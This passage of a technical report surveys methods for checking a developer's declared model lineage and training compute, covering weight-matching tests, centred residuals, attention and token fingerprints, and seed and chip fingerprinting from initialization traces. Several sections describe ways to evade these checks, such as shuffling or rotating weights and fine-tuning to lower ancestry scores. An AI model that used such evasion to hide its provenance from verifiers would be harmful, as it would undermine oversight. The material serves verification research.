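If the models were unrelated, every order of matches would be equally likely, because shuffling the reference model's rows would shuffle the matches in the same way. Five units have 120 possible orders. Only the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbours give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042.

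Several thousand units have too many possible orders to list, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation. They compute t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and look up the p-value in Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. The approximation is poor for the toy layer, where it gives 0.019 instead of 0.042, but it is very accurate for layers with thousands of units.

Five units can never provide strong evidence, since even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, and with that many units the correlation between unrelated models rarely exceeds 0.03. A correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value below one in ten million, yet it requires only about one unit in twenty to match its counterpart while the rest are matched at random. Further training would have to scramble almost all the units to remove the evidence.

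Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. The verifier computes

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

for L layers and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Three layers with p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.006, and 32 such layers combine to about 10^-14. Fisher's method requires the separate p-values to be independent. They are, because the verifier could shuffle the units of one layer without touching those of another.

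Zhu and colleagues also ran the matching on activations. They gave both models the same random tokens and recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded. Each row then lists one unit's responses instead of its weights, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Zhang and Goldstein propose that models keep such traces of their initialization because some changes to the weights, such as rotating the model's internal coordinates, don't affect its outputs. The loss is flat in those directions, so training doesn't move the weights along them, and the model keeps its random starting position there. This reasoning is exact only under ideal conditions, for algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Muon. It is harder to establish for Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Even so, their test gave very strong results for models that developers had trained on trillions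 of further tokens with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

That test rotates one model's vocabulary table to align it as closely as possible with the other's, then calculates how likely such a close alignment would be by chance. It classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models.

### What the test found on public models

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B and a documented history. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. For all 69, both versions of the row-matching test gave p-values at or below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. A separate control with two OLMo models, trained on the same data from different initializations, gave no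 sign of a relationship.

The table shows eight of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. Output divergence measures how much two models' next-word predictions differ, on a logarithmic scale where lower numbers mean more similar predictions.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Output divergence (log) | p-value, distance with 99 copies | p-value, matching weights | p-value, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
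| Llama 7B (first version) | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | < 10^-307 | < 10^-307 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | < 10^-307 | < 10^-307 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | < 10^-307 | < 10^-307 |
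| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | < 10^-307 | < 10^-307 |

Output divergence fails badly as a test of shared ancestry. The first Llama is unrelated to Llama 2 by the test's definition, but its predictions are closer to Llama 2's than any of the four real descendants' predictions are, so a verifier who looked for the most similar outputs would flag it first. Unrelated models can behave alike, and fine-tuning on code or mathematics changes a model's predictions without hiding where it came from. A disguising fine-tune is meant to change predictions, which gives a verifier even more reason to compare weights when it can.

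Llemma, a mathematics model, is the most heavily retrained of the four descendants. Meta trained Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens to make Code Llama, according to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025). Llemma's developers then trained Code Llama on another 200 billion, according to *Llemma* (2023). These figures add up to 700 billion, though Zhu and colleagues put the total at 750 billion. Either total is more than a third of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original training, yet the p-value was still too small for the computer to represent properly. A disguising fine-tune on a billion tokens would be several hundred times shorter, so it would have almost no chance of erasing this evidence by training alone.

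Miqu is closer to a false declaration. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b without explaining its origin, and its strong performance led people to speculate that it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked the model and that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value at the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin 70B, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

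The researchers already knew Miqu's ancestry, so this was a check of the method. It shows that the test works at 70 billion parameters on a model whose developer had not announced its parent. The test also detected the relationship even though the leaked file was quantized, meaning that its weights were stored with coarser rounding to save space.

If a developer copies only part of another model, the test result depends on which matrices the verifier compares. StripedHyena-Nous-7B took some of its components from Mistral 7B. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two models, the up matrices in the first block gave a p-value of 0.72, which suggests no relationship. But one of the attention matrices in that block gave 6 × 10^-190, and the vocabulary tables gave 2 × 10^-16. So a verifier should test several kinds of matrix, but can't combine the results with Fisher's method, because p-values from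 different matrices in the same block are not independent.

### Which model came first?

If the verifier finds that the declared model is related to a 10^25-operation model from the same developer, the developer can say that the declared model is a checkpoint saved after 10^24 operations, and that it later continued the run to produce the larger model. The independence test can't refute this, because it gives a positive result whichever model came first, or if both descended from a third model. Zhu and colleagues leave these distinctions to future work, and give the example of inferring that Llemma comes directly from Code Llama.

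Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to find the direction from outliers, the unusually large weights in a matrix. They measured these with kurtosis:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the layer and E means the average over the layer. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are more outliers. In their experiments it rose almost steadily during broad training, such as pretraining, and fell during specialized fine-tuning.

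To use this, the verifier must already know which kind of training connects the two models. Suppose the larger model has the higher kurtosis. If the connection is a short fine-tune, the larger model came first and the developer is lying. If it is continued pretraining, the declared model came first and the developer is telling the truth. The measurement can't settle the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagree about which kind of training took place.

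*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal that depends on direction. Fine-tuning a model on some examples raises the probability it gives them, and its descendants inherit most of that increase. Suppose a model is trained on legal questions and its child is trained further on medical ones. From parent to child, the probability of the medical examples jumps while that of the legal ones stays about the same, whereas from child to parent the probability of the medical examples drops.

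Using the actual training examples, Ogawa and colleagues identified the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with 17% or less for random guessing. But they assumed that the verifier has every intermediate model and knows the original base model and every fine-tuning task. A developer hiding a fine-tune would not provide any of this. If the verifier used ordinary web text as its examples, the method could even mistake the declared model for the earlier of the two, because it would predict the text worse than its true parent does.

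The distance between the models looks more useful to me than either method for this particular dispute, but 

it is untested on a disguise. A short fine-tune might change the weights by 0.5%. A real checkpoint from 10^24 operations would still have had nine-tenths of its training ahead of it, and would normally be much further from the finished model. If the two models are almost identical, the developer's account is hard to believe. Dated evidence would be better still. If the larger model was already on sale in March and the developer's records put the declared run in June, the declared model can't be the ancestor.

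### What the result has to contradict

Fine-tunes that developers disclose also test positive, so a positive result counts against a developer only if it conflicts with what the developer declared. The verifier therefore needs the developer to declare a family tree that lists each model's parent checkpoint or new random initialization, and the compute used at each step. The tree should also list the random seeds, so that the verifier doesn't mistake a reused seed for hidden descent.

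| Declared history | Test result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| New initialization, no parent | Related to the 10^25 model | The declared history is false |
| Fine-tuned from a 10^24 model, itself trained from scratch | Related to the 10^25 model | The declared history of the model or its parent is false |
| Branched off from the larger run at 10^23 | Related to the 10^25 model | The result fits the declaration |
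| Fine-tuned from a named public model | Unrelated to that public model | The named parent is false, or someone rearranged the weights |

A negative result can also be evidence, as the last row shows. Row matching detected all 69 related pairs, so a p-value of 0.5 against a declared parent is suspicious. If an honest developer had rearranged the units, it could explain the result by supplying their order.

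A false family tree still leaves the amount of compute open, because the test does not show when the two models split.

The verifier also needs the right model to compare with. Public records are little help, since Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lack information about their parentage. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that makes a wide search possible with less data. It compares a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights with a database of known base models. A full download of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 15 gigabytes. The tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

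Comparing the declared model with many others requires a stricter threshold. A verifier who tests it against 500 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.01 should expect about five false positives. Dividing the threshold by 500 gives 0.00002. Row matching can easily produce p-values that low, but a permutation test with 99 copies cannot.

If the suspected parent belongs to another company that won't share its weights, the verifier could instead use the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which requires the order of that company's training data but only query access to the declared model. They suggest that a company reluctant to reveal all its data could disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of its Wikipedia articles.

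These tests need a candidate parent to compare against. If the true parent is a secret run whose weights never left the developer's computers, the verifier would need a snapshot from the chips or an inspection to obtain one. But a company that spends 10^25 operations on a model usually wants to sell it, so the parent or another of its descendants may well be on the market under a different declaration. The verifier can therefore start by testing the developer's own models against one another. If two models declared as separate runs are related, at least one of the declarations is wrong.

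## Do signs of ancestry survive rearranged weights and further training?

Row matching works only if the declared model's hidden units stay in nearly their original order, so a developer can defeat it by shuffling them after the disguising fine-tune.

If someone shuffles a model's weights, a verifier can compare two parts of the model that must be shuffled the same way, or compute something that the shuffle leaves unchanged. Both approaches work well on public models. Long further training is harder to counter, but it is expensive.

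### One model, three sets of weights

A small feed-forward block might have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. Each output is the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight to that output.

| | Original | Reordered | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
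| Weights into unit 1 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 2, 4 |
| Weights into unit 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Weights out of unit 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 4 | 1, −0.5 |
| Weights out of unit 2 | 1, 4 | 2, −1 | 1, 4 |
| Unit values for the input (1, 1) | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Output | 8, 5 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |

The reordered version swaps the two units. The rescaled version doubles the weights into unit 1 and halves the weights out of it. All three versions give the same output for every input.

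For a block of any size, let W_in be the matrix of incoming weights, with one row per unit, and W_out the matrix of outgoing weights, with one column per unit. The two rearrangements are

reordering: W_in → P W_in and W_out → W_out Pᵀ

rescaling: W_in → S W_in and W_out → W_out S⁻¹

where P is a matrix that permutes the units and S multiplies each unit by its own positive factor. Reordering works in any ordinary feed-forward block. Rescaling W_in works only if doubling a unit's sum also doubles its value. That is true of the rule in the example but not of the smoother function in GPT-2. In Llama models, a developer can get the same effect by multiplying the up matrix and dividing the down matrix.

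An ordinary comparison of weights fails to match these copies to the original. The eight original weights and the eight reordered ones have a cosine similarity of −0.05, although the two blocks compute the same thing. If the rescaled copy used a factor of 100 instead of 2, its distance from the original would be 36 times the original's size.

Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with its base model. Shuffling lowered the cosine similarity of the weights, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.934 to 0.993. The Llama 2 assistant's similarity to Llama 2 fell by 0.993, so it was at most 0.007 after shuffling. OpenLLaMA, an unrelated model, scores 0.089 against Llama 2 without any shuffling. A verifier relying on this measure would therefore judge OpenLLaMA to be more closely related to Llama 2 than the shuffled assistant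 is.

### Two matchings that have to agree

In a Llama model, a hidden unit with gate row g and up row u turns an input x into the value

σ(g · x) × (u · x)

where σ is the activation function. If a developer moves a unit's gate row without its up row, the block multiplies the wrong pairs of numbers and the outputs change.

Zhu and colleagues build a test on this. They run the same text through both models and match hidden units by their gate responses, g · x. They then match the units again by their up responses, u · x. Instead of asking whether the matches follow the original order, they ask whether the two sets of matches agree. Here is a toy layer in which a developer has shuffled five units:

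| Reference unit | Best match by gate response | Best match by up response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

The matches by up response have a rank correlation of −0.2 with the original order, so the row-matching test detects nothing. But the correlation between the two columns is 0.9. Shuffling the declared model's units again would renumber them, but the two matches would still agree for the first three reference units. In a real layer, as with row matching, a small share of agreeing matches is strong evidence.

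This test lacks the exact guarantee. Shuffling a model's units moves the gate and up rows together, so it can't be used to estimate how often two unrelated models would agree by accident. Unrelated models might agree slightly if, for example, both have a few units with unusual gate and up responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the scores on the same 21 public models. As with row matching, the scores for unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and every related pair scored at or below 2.2 × 10^-308.

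The two unrelated OLMo models from the earlier control scored 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four points in training. The last score would be a false positive at a threshold of 0.05. But because related pairs score so low, a verifier can set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect almost all of them.

The gate and up test also works after a more thorough rearrangement, which rotates the model's internal coordinates and adjusts its normalization layers to match. Zhu and colleagues prove that this rearrangement leaves the outputs of a Llama-type model unchanged. They applied it to Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes, then compared each with the original Llama 2. Row matching gave p-values of 0.52, 0.69 and 0.77, while the gate and up test still gave p-values about as small as the computer could represent.

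### Rebuilt and missing layers

Nobody can list every change to the weights that would preserve a model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried replacing weights altogether. They took Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a new block that had random weights. They then trained the new block for 10,000 steps to imitate the old one. They did this for each block in turn and compared the new block with the corresponding block of Llama 2.

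The scores ranged from about 10^-614 to 10^-26. The weakest came from block 31, where the new block imitated the old one badly, with an error of 2.3 compared with 0.012 or less for the others. So a developer can't remove the evidence just by rebuilding a layer. The test also responds to more than inherited weights, because the new blocks inherited none. They had learned hidden units similar enough to the old ones for the matchings to agree. The experiment replaced only one block at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer rebuilt the whole model.

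The same test can find where the parts of a smaller model came from. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B (removing parts of it) and training the rest further. Zhu and colleagues compared every feed-forward block of the larger model with every block of the smaller one and kept the pairs that scored below 0.0001. All 28 blocks of the smaller model had a match, in the original order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta apparently removed them. Meta also cut the hidden units in the first block from 14,336 to 8,192, and the matches suggest that the units it kept came from across the whole block. For the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, the test found the origin of 13 of the 16 blocks.

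Pruning matters for a compute declaration because it changes the parameter count, the one figure a verifier can normally check by counting. A developer could prune a larger model to 70 billion parameters and declare it as a new model of that size. The 6ND rule would then leave out the compute used to train the larger model. If the verifier has the larger model, this test could reveal that the smaller one came from it.

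### A product that stays the same

Thakur and Khoury avoid matching hidden units. They multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming ones to get a single matrix for each block:

M = W_out W_in

Reordering doesn't change M, because (W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in. Rescaling doesn't change it either, because (W_out S⁻¹)(S W_in) = W_out W_in. M is the sum, over all hidden units, of each unit's outgoing weights times its incoming weights. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, and within a term, a factor of 2 on one set of weights cancels a factor of ½ on the other. In the example above, all three versions give an M with rows (5, 3) and (11, −6).

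Training gives even unrelated models a common component in M, so M is not yet a good sign of ancestry. In most modern language models, each block adds its output to a running state instead of replacing it. Training such a model pushes M toward a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose two unrelated models have these products:

| | First row | Second row |
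|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3, 1 | 0, −3 |
| Model B | −3, 0 | 1, −3 |

Their cosine similarity is 0.95, but all of it comes from the −3s on the diagonal. Without them, the similarity is zero. Thakur and Khoury remove this shared part by subtracting the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix. They call R the centred residual. To compare two models with n blocks each, they compute the cosine similarity between every R in one model and every R in the other, giving less weight to blocks where the identity part is weak. They then pair off the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average over the pairs:

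score = (1/n) × Σ cos(R_A, R_B)

A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none. In a benchmark of small GPT-2-style models, subtracting the identity part reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The uncentred products already separated related from unrelated models perfectly, so the subtraction widened the margin but wasn't essential there.

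### How far the score falls

The small models in this benchmark had 30 million parameters. For the public models, Thakur and Khoury compared each one with Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with its possible parent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model, stored with coarser rounding | 0.999 |
| Small model, fine-tuned for one more pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Small model, with 70% of its weights set to zero | 0.855 (lowest) |
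| Small model, distilled from the parent's outputs | 0.002 |
| Small model, trained independently | 0.003 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.995 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.336 |

The distilled models chose the same next token as the parent slightly more often than independent models did. But their ancestry score was no higher than that of the independent models, which is the correct result because they inherited no weights from the parent.

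The paper reports inconsistent scores for the seven unrelated public models. The text puts them all within 0.00005 of zero, but the results table lists OpenLLaMA at 0.0004, eight times that limit. Even if the table is right, Code Llama scored 840 times as high as OpenLLaMA. But a verifier can't calculate a very small p-value with so few unrelated models, however wide the gap.

The score didn't change measurably when the researchers shuffled the hidden units of the four public assistants. In a separate test on small networks, it still separated every related pair from every unrelated one after they reordered and rescaled the units and then trained the networks further. However, the score is vulnerable to a rotation of the internal coordinates, which would change R. Thakur and Khoury believe that nobody can do this to a Llama-type model without changing its outputs, but the proof by Zhu and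 colleagues contradicts this. A verifier who suspects such a rotation should rely on the gate and up test.

A developer could also try to lower the score directly. Thakur and Khoury tried this on small networks by adjusting the weights while keeping the outputs close to the original's. They used 0.084, the score of an independent network, as the threshold.

| Score after the attack | Increase in loss |
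|---|---|
| 0.91 or more | Almost none |
| 0.083, about the threshold | 1.5% |
| 0.054, reliably below the threshold | 12% |

A 12% increase in loss would deter a thief who wants to use the stolen model. It might not deter a developer who wants to disguise a model's training history, because that developer wants the model to predict text worse, and some of the damage would help. The higher loss would matter mainly if the developer also meant to sell the damaged model.

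The figures may not carry over to large models. The unrelated Llama-type models scored at most 0.0004, so an attacker would have to remove far more of the similarity to reach the threshold. But a large model has many more weights to adjust, which may make it easier to keep the outputs the same.

### Models with different architectures

The centred residual works only for models with the same number of blocks and the same width. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, avoid this limit by comparing how models' attention responds to small changes in a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the ones before it. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a table of these proportions for a given prompt. The method has four steps.

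1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a sentence saying that parallel lines never meet and another saying that they always do.
2. Run both prompts through the model and subtract one attention table from the other, head by head.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair of prompts yields a list of 3,072 numbers.
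4. Build a 60 by 60 table of how similar these lists are to one another. Do the same for the other model and compare the two tables.

The last step uses a measure called CKA:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

K_A and K_B are the two 60 by 60 tables after centring, so CKA is the cosine similarity between them. The tables are the same size no matter how many layers and heads each model has.

Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B is a pruned descendant of Llama 2 7B with 24 blocks instead of 32 and half the width. It scored 0.99 against its parent, while a direct comparison of the parameters gave 0.00. Code Llama and Llemma, the two heavily retrained descendants, also scored 0.99. Their high scores depend on the subtraction in step 2. When Zhang and colleagues used the attention tables for single prompts instead of differences, Code Llama scored 0.51 and Llemma 0.29.

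The method is less reliable at ruling out unrelated models. The abstract reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. But in the main test, with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 caught all the related models, and the reported precision of 0.82 implies that it also flagged eight unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.90 produced no false alarms, but the figures imply that it missed eight related models.

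Some of the results for merged models are also hard to reconcile. FuseLLM 7B, which combines several models, has a CKA score of 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.785 with MPT 7B. Because CKA is a cosine, Llama 2 and MPT must then score at least 0.72 with each other on the same prompts, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.22.

They also trained one model to suppress its response to some of the test prompts. When the attacker knew 12 of the prompts, the score on those 12 fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but the score on 60 new prompts stayed at 0.99. A verifier using this method should therefore keep its prompts secret and write new ones for each inspection. The experiment covered only one pair of models and 96 training steps, so a more determined attacker might do better.

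### When the verifier sees only outputs

A rearrangement can't affect a test that uses only outputs, but a disguising fine-tune can.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models by giving each one 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital, and recording the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. For each prompt, the score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The similarity of the two models is their average score over all the prompts.

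The tests covered 32 models from nine families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the results used the lists from a layer just before the end of the model, which requires access to its internals. But the final outputs worked slightly better for telling whether two models belonged to the same family. A pair from one family scored higher than a pair from different families 90% of the time, or 87% with only the top five tokens.

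| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its base model | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared only their training data scored higher than models that had inherited weights, so a high score can't show that one model descends from another. This is a serious problem for checking declarations, because an honest developer may well train several models from scratch on the same data.

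The method is better at suggesting likely parents. DeepSeek made five of the models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. DeepSeek calls them distilled, but they also inherited weights. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 possible parents for each one. The true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four. A verifier with query access could use such a ranking to decide which weights to ask for.

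### What each test needs

| Test | Access needed | Changes it has withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row matching | Weights of both models, same architecture | Very long further training | Fails if someone reorders the units |
| Gate and up matching | Weights of both models, and the ability to run them | Reordering, rotation, pruning, one rebuilt block | No exact p-value |
| Centred residual | Weights of both models, same depth and width | Reordering, rescaling, coarser rounding | Rotation would change it |
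| AttnDiff | Attention tables from both models | Pruning and very long further training | False alarms at low thresholds |
| TokenPrint | Each model's most likely next tokens | Any rearrangement, coarser rounding | Can't tell shared data from shared weights |

For a declared model whose weights are available, the gate and up test is the best-supported option. The centred residual is a useful second check because it needs no text and very little computation. If the two tests disagree, the verifier has reason to look for a rotation.

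### How much training would hide a parent?

Rearranging the weights costs the developer nothing, but the gate and up test makes it largely pointless. Further training weakens some signs of ancestry, but the developer has to pay for it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, has a centred-residual score of 0.996, close to that of an exact copy. Code Llama's score fell to 0.336 after 500 billion tokens of further training, a quarter as many as in Llama 2's original training. For a 70-billion-parameter model originally trained on 24 trillion tokens, the same proportion would be 6 trillion tokens, which would take 2.5 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times the total that the developer declared. If the drop depends on the number of tokens rather than the proportion, 500 billion tokens would still take 2.1 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the declared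 total. Either way, the score would probably remain far above that of any unrelated model.

The score depends on more than the amount of training. The small GPT-2-style models went through their data three times in the original training and once more in the fine-tune. The fine-tune therefore added a third to their training, proportionally more than Code Llama's did, yet the score fell only to 0.980. They continued on the same kind of text, while Code Llama moved from general text to code. A disguising fine-tune on unusual material might therefore weaken the score faster than its length suggests, but a billion-token fine-tune would be only 1/500 as long as Code Llama's.

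The suppression experiments show that a short fine-tune aimed at the ancestry score itself is a more serious threat. That fine-tune would have to both lower the score and shift the compute signal, and none of these four papers tests whether one fine-tune can do both. It would also have to defeat several tests at once, because lowering the centred-residual score might leave the gate and up matchings in agreement, and a verifier can easily check both the score and the matchings.

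## What can one checkpoint reveal about its own past?

A verifier that has only the declared 70-billion-parameter model, with no earlier checkpoint or suspected parent, can still look for initialization traces, the remnants of the random starting values left in the trained weights. These can show which random seed, and even which kind of chip, the developer used. The verifier can also look for signs that someone trained the model to seem less capable. The closest evidence on such signs comes from models that researchers trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

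### How a chip leaves its mark on the starting weights

Before training, a program fills the matrices with numbers from a pseudorandom number generator. The numbers look random, but a single starting number, the seed, determines all of them, so a developer can repeat an experiment exactly.

A chip fills a large matrix by dividing the work among threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed, and the threads take positions in turn. If thread A's list begins A1, A2, A3 and the other threads' lists follow the same pattern, the first eight positions look like this:

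| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Both rows use the same lists but agree only in the first three positions. With T threads and everything counted from zero, position i receives number ⌊i/T⌋ from thread i mod T.

T depends on the chip. In PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, a large initialization runs 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processor cores, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026).

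| Nvidia chips | Generation | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

By the formula above, an H100 and a B200 with the same seed would produce the same values for only the first 270,336 entries (0.4%) of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix.

### Recovering the seed after training

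Training overwrites most, but not all, of a language model's starting values. The model's vocabulary table has a row for every token, and developers often reserve rows for tokens that never appear in the training text. Those rows can keep their starting values almost exactly, while the other weights stay only faintly correlated with where they started.

A faint correlation is enough when there are millions of weights. Suppose the verifier guesses a seed and a thread count, generates the starting values they would produce, and finds a correlation of r with n trained weights. In standard deviations, or sigmas, the result lies about

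z = r√n

above what chance would give on average. If r is only 0.01, a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix gives a z of 82. A wrong seed gives unrelated numbers and a z that rarely exceeds 3.

The verifier has to try many guesses, though, and some wrong ones will score well by luck. The highest score among N wrong guesses is roughly √(2 ln N), which is 7.7 for six trillion guesses. A score of 82 is still conclusive in a search that large, but 5 isn't evidence of a correct guess because wrong guesses will score higher by chance.

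In the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user asked whether the seed could be recovered from a model's weights. The reply was that this "wouldn't be possible" without a record of the seed, and that different hardware might produce different numbers anyway. Those hardware differences make it possible to identify the chip the model was trained on.

### The Unemployment Labs study

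Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group, published the results of such a search on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The study concerned export controls, since Nvidia needs a US licence to sell Blackwell chips to China. It had four steps:

1. Try about six trillion combinations of seed and layout against the public weights of each company's models.
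2. Keep the combination that best reproduces the surviving pattern.
3. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search.
4. For two of the models, generate the starting values again on real Blackwell chips.

The third step guards against luck, because a combination that came out best in the search by chance has no advantage on weights the search didn't use.

Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

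| Company | Earlier model, matching Hopper | Later models, matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, 148 cores; V4-Pro, 152 cores (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3, 152 cores (July 2026); Kimi K3.1-Pro, 152 cores (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3, 148 cores (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, 152 cores (October 2026) |

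DePue expected the strongest match produced by chance in the whole search to reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the study reached 20 sigma.

*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99. Of those, 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not produce these values. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training.

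DePue also checked 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware, and the method agreed with the developer every time. With no errors in 24 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12% at the usual 95% confidence level. The agreement supports the method's identification of the chip. It also suggests that developers usually create the starting weights on the same kind of chip they train on, since the hardware they disclose is normally the training hardware.

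The one rival explanation was the AMD MI300X, which produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips if someone sets it to use 148 or 152 of its units. But Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations. Owen reports that the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched Nvidia's results in 363 of the 377 values where the two differ, and AMD's in none. The same comparison was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

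The press mostly accepted the findings and sometimes claimed more than DePue. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong and describes it as showing which chips trained the models, although DePue claims only to know which chips created the starting weights. A company could create those weights on one system and train on another, and could rent either outside China. Сизов (2026), in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, also makes the point about offshore data centres, and includes no reply from the four companies. DePue put code and weight samples online so that others could repeat part of the work, but according to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings by 16 November.

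### A shared seed and a later addition

Two of the results would interest a verifier who cares about training history rather than chips.

Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). The shared seed is evidence of ancestry, and a verifier can read it from each model separately. A company that refused to share its weights could let an inspector read the seed and record it in a register. A verifier could then check the seed of any newly declared model against that register.

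A shared seed is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than similar weights are. Many programmers choose the same few seeds, such as 42, and a company may use one seed for every run. If the seeds match, the verifier should then compare the weights directly with the tests of shared ancestry. Moonshot's names K3 and K3.1 already imply that the two models are related, so the shared seed is consistent with what the company has said.

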